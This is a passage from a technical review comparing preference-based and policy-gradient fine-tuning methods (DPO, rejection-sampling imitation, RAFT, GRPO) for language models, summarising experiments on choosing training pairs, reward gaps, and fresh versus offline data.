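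In their own experiments, Truong and colleagues found that plain DPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and runs code. For DPO, they sampled four attempts per question from the current policy and paired the best with the worst. DPO scored 61.6% against Flow-GRPO's 69.6% on one test of search questions, and 61.5% against 77.2% on another. It scored 21.3% against 33.1% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 30% against 40% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, a difference of three problems. DPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO only after they added comparisons between individual steps of the two attempts, which gave it information that neither the best-worst pair nor GRPO's single reward per attempt contains.

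## Experiments on which pair to give DPO

The low scores Truong and colleagues found for plain DPO may be due to its loss function or to their use of best-worst pairs. Several teams have kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs.

### Why the worst of many samples trains poorly

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses soon stops helping best-worst selection, even though the best response gets better and its contrast with the worst gets sharper. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B and two of Mistral-7B. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, and a reward model scored them. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

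The instruction-tuned Llama model started with a win rate of 23.8%. DPO on the best and worst of two responses raised it to 31.9%, and DPO on the best and worst of five raised it to 45.2%. The win rate reached 46.9% with 20 responses but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models didn't improve steadily with more responses either.

To find a better pair, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 200 rewards for each prompt. They picked the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it, and added the highest and lowest scorers. These seven positions give 21 possible pairs. For each of the four starting models they trained one policy per pair, 84 in all. The pair that did best most consistently took its chosen response from two standard deviations above the mean and its rejected response from two below.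 It brought the instruction-tuned Llama model to 48.2%. They then repeated 11 of the pairings on that model with 400 samples per prompt:

| Position of the rejected response | Win rate, chosen response is the maximum | Win rate, chosen response is 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
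| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

In the table, when the chosen response is the maximum, rejected responses anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it give about the same result. Only the minimum and responses well above the mean do clearly worse. This supports a looser rule than that of Xiao and colleagues, who conclude that a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial.

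They also tried rejected responses three and four standard deviations below the mean, which gives a rough idea of the noise. If rewards are roughly normal, 200 samples seldom contain anything that low, so the closest response is usually the minimum. These two datasets were therefore nearly identical to the one that used the minimum, and the three gave win rates of 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%. A difference of one point could be chance, but moving the rejected response up to two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.1%, four points above the highest of the three.

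Xiao and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting. Of the six datasets whose training loss they tracked, the one with maximum-minimum pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best model. They also give a theoretical argument, based on the fact that the gap between the best and worst of $n$ normally distributed rewards grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. They put this gap into DPO's loss and observe that the loss flattens when the gap is large.

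That step doesn't work as written, because DPO's loss depends on the policy's own margin, which starts at zero however far apart the rewards are. The same result may still arise indirectly. The lowest of 400 responses is probably obviously bad, for example because it breaks off or ignores the question. If the policy quickly learns this difference, the margin grows and DPO gives the pair less weight before the policy has learned any finer distinction. This would explain the low training loss, but it is a conjecture.

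Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all $n$ samples, as the chosen response, with the worst of five samples drawn at random, as the rejected response. They use the worst of five to approximate a reward two standard deviations below the mean. For normal rewards it is actually about 1.2 standard deviations below on average, which seems low enough, judging by the table. With this method, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop between 100 and 200 for the instruction-tuned Llama.

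Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 400 improved the instruction-tuned Llama by only about four points but required scoring 80 times as many responses. An earlier project with the same setup reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples, only 0.9 points below the 400-sample result.

Developers who must run a simulator to score each response will usually sample far fewer responses. In a group of four to eight, the worst response is on average 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, which is within the range that worked well. Pairing the best response with the worst is therefore reasonable for small groups, unless the simulator gives very low scores for certain failures, in which case even a small group can contain an extreme outlier.

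### How wide the reward gap should be

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also found that pairs with very wide score gaps are poor training data. They collected eight responses per prompt, four from the 8-billion-parameter model they were training and four from other models. A 70-billion-parameter judge scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained separate models on pairs with a gap of 1 point, of 2 or 3 points, and of 4 or more. The model trained on the middle range had a benchmark average 1.3 points above the model trained on narrow gaps and 5.4 points above the model trained on wide ones.

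They also varied the score of the chosen response while keeping the distribution of gaps the same. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave a result 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A pair that scored 9 and 7 is therefore better to train on than one that scored 3 and 1.

The result for wide gaps is partly due to differences in the prompts. A gap of 4 or more is possible only where at least one response scored 5 or lower, so the three sets of pairs contain different mixes of prompts. He and colleagues found separately that prompts with similar scores across models make better training data than prompts with widely varying scores. When they added their recommendations one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, selecting pairs with moderate gaps raised the average by only 0.45 points, while selecting pairs whose chosen response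 scored high raised it by 1.36.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that the reward gap is only half of what matters. A pair has more to teach if the rewards differ a lot and the policy doesn't yet separate the two responses. They rank pairs by

$$|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|\;-\;|\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)|$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. DPO's implied rewards are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use the implied reward of SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

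They kept the top 40% of pairs from existing datasets, about 24,000, and trained a Llama and a Gemma model on them, mainly with SimPO. The two models scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on a random 40%, and 4.7 and 7.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. Selecting by reward gap alone helped less.

The evidence for their measure is weaker with DPO. In a later experiment, Huang and colleagues added 10,000 pairs to an initial 10,000. The Llama model reached 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when they used the combined measure to select the added pairs from model-rewritten prompts. It reached 40.0% when they selected by reward gap alone, and 42.7% when they used ordinary prompts without selection.

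Huang and colleagues look for wide gaps while He and colleagues warn against them, but their scales aren't comparable. Huang and colleagues subtract the policy's implied gap from a reward model's, while He and colleagues count points on a judge's scale. Both select pairs across prompts, so their results concern which prompts to train on as well as which responses. Xiao and colleagues measure gaps in standard deviations and choose among responses to the same prompt, as best-worst selection does.

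Where the responses came from may also explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues used datasets with about five samples per prompt, where the worst response is rarely extreme. Wide gaps were harmful when the lowest response came from hundreds of samples or from a mixed pool of models. The results agree on narrow gaps, since Xiao and He both found that pairs with nearly equal rewards trained poorly.

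### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

A wider gap can come from a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the two separately. Its experiments use five responses per prompt, mostly from other models, and a reward model ranks them from best to worst. Each result is the average of three runs.

With the larger of two datasets, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. When the worst response was always the rejected one, choosing better and better responses gave 25.8%, 26.7%, 30.9% and 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, scores ranged from 33.6% to 36.5% across the four possible rejected responses. Changing the chosen response therefore moved the score by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for the rejected response. The paper treats the differences between rejected responses as having no clear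 pattern, but best-worst pairs did better than the other pairs on four of the five benchmarks. This agrees with the finding that the worst of five is a good choice for the rejected response.

In this design, improving the chosen response also widens the gap. In a further experiment that held the gap roughly constant, better chosen responses still added 7.1 and 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points. These results fit the paper's theorem that DPO can reduce to SFT on the chosen responses.

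Because most of the responses came from other models, a better chosen response could teach the model something it would rarely have written itself. A model that trains on its own samples can improve the chosen response only by sampling more. Xiao and colleagues' recipe samples more to improve the chosen response while keeping the rejected response at the worst of five, and its smaller results are a better guide to the gains such a model is likely to get.

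Which model wrote the rejected response can matter more than the response's score. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also mixes in rejected responses from the model being trained. Making such data 10% of the total raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Taking a larger share of the rejected responses from the model being trained can be harmful. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The students, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first learned to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o and then trained with DPO on other programming problems. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o program. The rejected response was a program that failed at least one test, written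 by the student or a smaller model.

Before DPO, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 60.2% of the test problems. More SFT on the chosen programs raised this to 60.9%. DPO raised it to 62.6% when the rejected programs came from a 3-billion-parameter model, but lowered it to 58.2% when they were the student's own failures and to 59.6% when they were failures from the student's original version, before it imitated GPT-4o. Across all student sizes, rejected programs from a smaller model in the same family beat both kinds of own failures in all 18 combinations. Generating them with the smaller models also cost 1% to 50% as much.

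Cai and colleagues found that a source's rejected programs tended to be less useful the higher the probability the student assigned them. They also found that much of the benefit depended little on the particular mistake. For the 7-billion-parameter student, failed programs reassigned to the wrong problems worked as well (58.6%) as correctly matched ones (58.5%). Programs with shuffled tokens still worked better than gibberish of the same length at every student size.

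These findings may not apply when one model writes both responses. If the teacher writes every chosen response and the student every rejected one, DPO can lower its loss by favouring the teacher's style over everything typical of the student, including what the student does well. In a similar test by He and colleagues, the high-scoring responses came from other models and the low-scoring ones from the model being trained. Training on these pairs lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9. Training on pairs in which either response could come from the model gave an average of 29.4.

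The most relevant experiment by Cai and colleagues keeps the source of the failed programs fixed. They sampled eight failed programs per problem and selected one to which the 14-billion-parameter student assigned a low probability, one at random, or one to which it assigned a high probability. The three selections had passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. GPT-4o still wrote the chosen responses. When the original version of the student wrote the failed programs, the results were 59.9%, 59.4% and 59.5%. This half-point difference is small compared with the three-point difference between using that model's failed programs and using those of the 3-billion-parameter model. The experiment gives a developer who samples from a single model little reason to look for improbable rejected responses.

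Pairing the policy's own best responses with a smaller model's failures is also risky. He and colleagues tested a version of this, using the trained model's high-scoring responses as chosen and other models' low-scoring ones as rejected. The average score was 23.4, six points below training on mixed pairs. Other models' responses were useful when they appeared on both sides. In a separate comparison with the same distribution of gaps, training on mixed pairs scored 2.6 points higher than training on pairs from the trained model alone.

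### Varying the number of samples

If more samples mainly improve the chosen response, a developer can stop sampling once a better one is unlikely. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a stopping rule. The method draws three responses and uses their rewards to estimate a normal distribution, including the uncertainty about its mean and variance. It then calculates how much more sampling is expected to raise the best reward. If the expected gain is smaller than a minimum gain per sample set by the developer, sampling stops. Otherwise the method draws another response and updates the estimate.

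When the rule was used to select a single answer to each mathematics problem, a 7-billion-parameter model needed an average of 6.5 samples instead of 32, while accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. Wan and colleagues also used the rule to collect best-worst pairs for seven rounds of DPO, sampling between 3 and 16 responses per problem. Accuracy was comparable to that of a version that always sampled 16, and the adaptive version needed fewer samples as training went on.

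The two versions also ranked responses differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling less. The fixed version used only a reward model's score. The adaptive version also checked the final answer, doubling a positive score if the answer was correct and halving it if it was wrong. Better rankings may have made up for the smaller groups.

The stopping rule doesn't depend on the rejected response. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that this does little harm, and stopping early even makes an extreme outlier less likely. The rule is useful with simulators because each sample takes a lot of computation. But if a simulator gives the same response different scores on different runs, the rule counts this as variation between responses, and sampling may continue until a response gets a high score by chance.

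### What the middle of the group is worth

Responses from the middle of a group make good rejected responses. In the 400-sample experiment of Xiao and colleagues, when the chosen response was the maximum, rejecting an average response instead of one two standard deviations below the mean lowered the result by less than a point. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites an earlier study by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Middle responses are much less useful as chosen responses, as the drop from 36.5% to 26.7% with a medium-quality one shows. A developer who can use only one pair per prompt therefore loses little by leaving out the middle responses, provided the pair includes the best one.

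The middle scores can still help a developer choose the pair. Without them, the developer can't tell whether the lowest response is typical of the group's weaker answers or an outlier.

These experiments all replace one kind of pair with another, and none measures how much DPO would gain from also training on the remaining pairs in the same group. The poor results for mediocre chosen responses don't count against GRPO. In the farewell-speech example, training DPO only on C and D would favour C. GRPO also includes that comparison, but C's losses to A and B outweigh its win over D, so GRPO makes C less likely.

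## Controlled comparisons with verifiers and reward models

Fine-tuning on the best responses and DPO on a single pair per prompt both leave out responses that GRPO uses. An experiment can measure the value of those extra responses only if all the methods use the same starting model, prompts, rewards and number of samples, and generate new responses equally often. Verifiers and reward models make such experiments practical because they score a response quickly and give it the same score every time.

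Most experiments in this section use right-or-wrong rewards, so imitation here means fine-tuning on every correct answer rather than on one response per prompt.

### Imitating correct answers compared with GRPO

Xiong and colleagues found only a small gap between imitation and GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a pool of about 860,000 problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers from the current policy for each of 1,024 problems and checked them with a verifier. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem. They tuned each method separately and report one score for each, with no spread across training runs.

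| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT trains the model to imitate the correct answers. RAFT++ adds the clipped probability ratios from GRPO's objective, which correct for changes in the policy during training on a batch. Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, while RAFT++ trailed it by only 0.2 and 0.8, so most of the gap came from RAFT's lack of this correction and not from GRPO's use of wrong answers. The clipping was essential, since a version with ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

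Wrong answers mattered later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time and finds few new solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ in the later stage. Wrong answers may therefore help GRPO partly by preserving variety, which a developer can also do in other ways.

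To find out why GRPO works, Xiong and colleagues separately tested the ways it differs from Reinforce, an older policy-gradient method that weights each response by its raw reward, here 1 or -1. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce makes them all less likely without indicating what to write instead. GRPO ignores such problems because equal rewards give advantages of zero. Dropping these problems from Reinforce's training produced the largest improvement in training reward. Also dropping problems with four correct answers brought Reinforce's benchmark scores to 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation then added little.

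Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is filtering out problems for which every sampled answer is wrong. One of their own results doesn't fit this conclusion well, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those problems zero weight, yet Reinforce with only that change earned no more reward than plain Reinforce. The filtering also can't explain why GRPO beats imitating correct answers, since imitation learns nothing from those problems either.

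Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. He registered his hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before any training run, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base three times with each method on each of three sets of problems. In each problem, the model must take a range of integers, apply steps such as keeping only the even numbers or squaring each number, and compute a result such as the median.

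For imitation, Chaudhry sampled once from the starting model, taking 192 answers per problem, then fine-tuned on the correct ones for several epochs, using the best of nine settings. GRPO ran for 300 steps with one untuned recipe. The current policy generated eight answers to each of eight problems at each step, for a total of 19,200 answers over the run. The test set had 300 new problems, and the starting model solved 67.3% of them.

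| Training problems | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 problems the starting model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Only the comparison on the 73 problems was part of the registered plan. GRPO had more samples there, 19,200 against 14,016, but its lead was almost as large on the other two sets, where both methods had 19,200. GRPO's answers were also longer, and they more often hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every truncated imitation answer counted as right and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

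Training imitation on only the 73 problems tested the filtering explanation directly. The starting model had got between one and seven of eight answers right on each problem, so a typical GRPO group would contain both right and wrong answers. Chaudhry predicted that training imitation on the same selection would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, imitation scored 2.7 points lower than when trained on the full mixed set. The selection had removed 20 hard problems and 7 easy ones. Most of the hard ones had at least one correct answer among the 192 samples, so imitation lost useful examples.

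Chaudhry then repeated imitation for three rounds on the 73 problems, sampling from the newest policy each time. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because the repeated version also trained on more answers, and testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

### What could reconcile the two results

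The sampling schedules differ greatly. RAFT sampled new answers from its policy at every iteration, while Chaudhry's imitation used samples from the starting model or, at most, from three successive policies. GRPO sampled from a new policy 300 times. Chaudhry considers this difference a likely reason for the disagreement but did not test imitation with a fresh sample at every step.

Policy gradient theory also predicts a small gap when samples are fresh. A constant baseline then cancels on average, so weighting correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, as imitation does, gives the same average direction for a given problem as subtracting a baseline first. However, imitation is noisier because it still gives every correct answer full weight on a problem the policy nearly always solves, while GRPO gives those answers less weight, and none when all answers are correct. The argument fails once the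 samples are old, and imitation then pulls the policy towards a fixed set of answers.

Xiong and colleagues also used a larger budget. In 100 iterations, their policies generated more than 400,000 answers, over 20 times as many as in Chaudhry's entire GRPO run, and to far more problems. Training on many fresh answers averages out noise that would hurt a smaller run.

The balance between easy and hard problems may matter too. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated his imitation data. In the mixed set, the 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of 7,961 training examples. GRPO sampled eight answers each time it visited a problem, and 85% of its improvement on that set came from hard test problems. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per problem might narrow the gap. Strict best-response SFT has such a limit, so his experiment may understate how well it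 performs.

Differences in how the researchers measured accuracy don't explain the disagreement, though they affect how large the gains look. Xiong and colleagues scored randomly sampled answers, while Chaudhry mainly scored answers produced by choosing the most probable token at each step. Chaudhry's gap between imitation and GRPO was even wider on sampled answers, where the starting model scored 42.5%, imitation between 51.2% and 54.4%, and GRPO between 70.1% and 77.1%. Rewarding the model only for stating an answer in the expected form, right or wrong, raised the sampled score to 60.3%, so some of the large improvements over the starting model that Xiong and colleagues found may also come from better formatting.

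Imitation can perform worse than policy gradients even when it trains on fresh samples. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for a badly formatted answer. RAFT and GRPO both sampled 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and made the same number of updates. RAFT trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points at every size. With 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT reached 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing, while GRPO reached 44.4%. The largest GRPO model reached 80.5%.

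This task may put imitation at an unusual disadvantage. A model that guesses is right about a third of the time, so many of the responses that RAFT imitates combine bad reasoning with a lucky choice. GRPO also trains on responses in which the same reasoning accompanies a wrong choice, and gives those a negative weight. In the two larger models, RAFT's reward levelled off or fell during training, while GRPO's kept rising.

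Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, isolated the effect of wrong answers more narrowly. They ran GRPO with groups of eight on 1,800 school mathematics problems, then repeated the run with every negative advantage set to zero. This change lowered the average over five English mathematics benchmarks from 25.6% to 17.0% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which started at 19.8%. The average dropped only from 37.3% to 35.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 20.1% to 19.8% for a Llama model with 1 billion. Negative advantages thus prevented a collapse in the smallest model and made little difference in the other two. In *Aletheia*, wrong answers do not become less useful as models get larger, so the task probably matters more than the number of parameters.

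### DPO and GRPO on equally fresh data

DPO also learns from failures, and how it compares with GRPO depends heavily on when the policy writes the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied this timing while keeping the DPO loss. All runs started from an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The paper tested offline DPO, online DPO that sampled new responses at every training step, and intermediate versions in which the copy of the model that wrote responses received the latest parameters only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. GRPO was fully online and used groups of eight responses for mathematics.

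The mathematics runs used a verifier, and each DPO pair had a random correct answer and a random wrong one. The instruction-following runs used 1,000 user prompts and a reward model, and DPO trained on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. GPT-4o judged the responses for the instruction-following benchmarks in the table.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
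|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

A typical published comparison would show only offline DPO and GRPO, with GRPO 4.4 points ahead on Math500. That lead combines a 5.0-point gain from moving DPO online and a 0.6-point loss from switching from online DPO to GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the fresh data from online training added 21.8 points to DPO's score, and online DPO beat GRPO by 5.1.

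GRPO led online DPO by 3.9 points on Arena-Hard, but online DPO led by 3.7 when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge. Neither method was consistently better. The paper's standard errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, not from repeating the training, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The effect of fresh data is less certain in mathematics than the table suggests. The offline mathematics run kept DPO's original reference model, but Lanchantin and colleagues updated it in the online and partly online runs because online DPO otherwise tended to collapse into very short answers. The instruction-following runs all kept a fixed reference model, and offline DPO lagged even further behind there. Length may have contributed to the instruction-following results, since the reward model gave higher scores to longer responses. But Lanchantin and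 colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it.

Training can use somewhat outdated responses without harm. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the responses every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. With only 1,000 instruction prompts, 100 steps amounted to about three passes through the data, and training at that interval was unstable.

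In the same experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether DPO would gain from using the rest of the group, a question that work on pair selection leaves open. They averaged the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer to each mathematics problem, and performance did not change substantially compared with using one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss also made no substantial difference. The rewards marked answers only as right or wrong, so these results don't show what the extra pairs would add under graded rewards, where answers can also receive intermediate scores.

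In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO scored much lower than GRPO (48.8% against 56.3%), even though both generated new responses during training. They ran iterative DPO with code from a different project, so the implementation may explain part of the 7.5-point gap. Online DPO needs careful tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues report that it often diverged suddenly until they changed a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates.

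An earlier experiment in *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the loss from that of the data's age. It trained small models on four artificial tasks with 50,000 preference pairs. Offline DPO used the pairs directly, while online DPO and PPO sampled from the current policy and used a reward model trained on the pairs. On a task that rewards the number of different nouns in a short text, offline DPO scored 12, PPO 24.9 and online DPO 33.2. Online DPO beat both other methods on all four tasks, while PPO beat offline DPO on two and lost to it on the other two.

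### Comparisons that change the data as well as the method

Many published comparisons have this gap, because developers tend to run each method in its customary form. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) give a clear example in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions about cause and effect with numerical answers. Before the comparison, a short round of SFT had brought the model to 51.0%. Further SFT raised it to 70.2%, DPO to 52.4% and GRPO to 93.5%, averaged over five test runs.

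DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote both responses in every DPO pair, using a worked solution for the chosen response but not for the rejected one. GRPO instead trained the model on its own answers, which it generated anew throughout training. The 41-point difference between DPO and GRPO therefore combines the effects of a different loss, a different source of responses, fresh data and a different number of responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning is crucial. Their results are compatible with that, but they did not test online DPO or repeated imitation, either of which might have produced much of the same gain.

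The low DPO score supports a narrower comparison with SFT, which scored 17.8 points higher using chosen responses built by the same procedure. If DeepSeek-R1 used much the same method in both the chosen and rejected responses, DPO would learn little of that method from the contrast between them, while SFT teaches it directly. DPO also scored below SFT on every other model tested, and it lowered a Mistral model's score from 15.1% to 6.7%.

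*Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports a different ranking on an arithmetic task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Offline DPO did considerably better than SFT, and online GRPO did better still. The paper suggests that fresh data may explain GRPO's lead.

*Aletheia* also compares offline DPO with online GRPO and finds a gap that depends strongly on model size. DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 with 14 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the gap to the value of online learning, although the two methods also use different losses. They also tested a version of GRPO that trained on somewhat older data because it made several updates on each large batch of responses. It scored 5.4 points below online GRPO at the smallest size, 9.6 below at 7 billion and 5.3 below at 14 billion. For the largest model, older data alone therefore lowered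 the score nearly as much as switching to offline DPO.

At the smallest size, DPO scored about 21%, well below fresh imitation at 32%, mostly because only 43% of its responses contained a readable answer. At 14 billion parameters, offline DPO scored about 74% and fresh imitation about 68%. DPO on old data can therefore beat imitation on new data if the model is strong enough to train stably. At that size, DPO's cost per training step was also less than a fifth of GRPO's, including the cost of creating its dataset.

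Policy gradients can also work on older data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that reuses earlier samples and matches or outperforms GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. Together with the DPO runs refreshed every 100 steps, this suggests that a policy can learn well from responses by a fairly recent version of itself, whereas offline DPO uses responses from the starting version throughout.

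### An audit in which DPO gained most

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found the opposite ranking, with DPO first and GRPO last. They studied whether a model follows a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts the answer the model has memorized. For example, if a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that follows it answers "Rome". Their main measure is the share of responses that give the passage's answer, out of those that give either that answer or the memorized one.

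The main test used 1,089 questions that the starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, could answer from memory. The starting model followed the passage 55.8% of the time. Averaged over four training runs, DPO raised this by 9.2 points, and SFT on examples with conflicting passages raised it by 6.3. The two versions of GRPO that were run four times raised it by 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither gain was clearly different from zero.

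These runs had very different training data. DPO trained on 4,500 preference pairs about passages that contradict known facts, in which the preferred response follows the passage. In the SFT data, 78% of the examples contained such a conflict. Four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions with accurate passages, so their training included no responses that followed a false passage over the model's memory. They were rewarded for things such as a correct answer or a proper citation.

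Each method mostly improved the behavior covered by its training data. GRPO raised the quality score on its ordinary questions from 0.442 to 0.563, while DPO left it at 0.444. On a test drawn from the same source as its preference pairs, DPO increased the share of answers that followed the passage from 58.6% to 96.4%. Gupta and Gupta state that they compare complete recipes, which differ in objective, data and budget. The ranking therefore provides little evidence about how DPO's loss compares with GRPO's.

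The fifth version of GRPO is the most relevant because it trained the model on conflicting passages and rewarded it for giving the answer in the passage. It gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta ran it once, for 200 steps, so the small gain could just as easily reflect a weak training recipe as a weakness of the method.

Gupta and Gupta also considered whether GRPO rarely sampled the answer it needed to learn from. On the training questions, the passage's answer appeared in only 38.0% of the groups of eight samples. In 61.3% of the groups, all eight rewards were equal, so GRPO learned nothing from them. The model could already produce the behaviour on the test questions, where the answer appeared in 97.8% of the groups and only 6.0% had equal rewards.

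To test the explanation, they first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples. The passage's answer then appeared in 45.3% of the training groups, and the model followed conflicting passages 2.3 points more often. Running the same GRPO recipe from this point added only 0.1 points. This doesn't confirm the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the fine-tuning made the answer more common without giving GRPO more groups to learn from. About 62% of the groups still had equal rewards.

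### Whether the policy ever writes a good response

Like GRPO, DPO and fine-tuning on the best responses cannot learn from a group with no correct response when the policy writes all the responses and the reward is only right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 7.7% chance of containing a correct one, while 192 samples have about an 85% chance. Graded rewards reduce the problem because even a poor group has a best response, though training on it may improve the policy little.

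DPO and SFT can avoid this limit by using responses from another source. Standard GRPO samples from its own policy, so developers usually add outside examples in an earlier round of SFT. The experiment by Chen and colleagues began with such a round. On questions about whether a cause was necessary for an outcome, the original 14-billion-parameter model was right 1.4% of the time. If all those questions were equally hard, only about one in nine groups of eight responses would have contained a correct answer. The initial SFT raised accuracy to 78.8%, and GRPO then raised it to 92.8%, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. On questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, the initial SFT lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 15.6%, and GRPO then raised it to 90.0%. At 15.6% accuracy, a group of eight would still contain at least one correct answer about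 three times in four, again assuming equal difficulty.

Chaudhry's results show that having a correct answer somewhere in the samples isn't enough. His starting model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The imitation runs on the mixed set had correct answers to 95 of the 100 training problems, in principle more than enough to learn from, but few of those answers were for the hard problems where GRPO made most of its gains.

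## Experiments in simulated environments

Scoring a response takes longer with a game, robot simulator or driving simulator than with a verifier, so researchers who train with these simulators rarely repeat a training run many times. Most of these researchers also compared training methods as part of building a better agent or planner, so few of their comparisons change only the learning signal.

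### Plans for an agent in a game

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO directly. In its system, SuperIgor, a language model with 14 billion parameters turns an instruction, such as crafting a furnace and then collecting wood, into a list of steps. A much smaller agent, trained with PPO, carries out the steps in CrafText, a world similar to a simplified Minecraft. An attempt succeeds only if the agent achieves everything in the instruction and nothing else.

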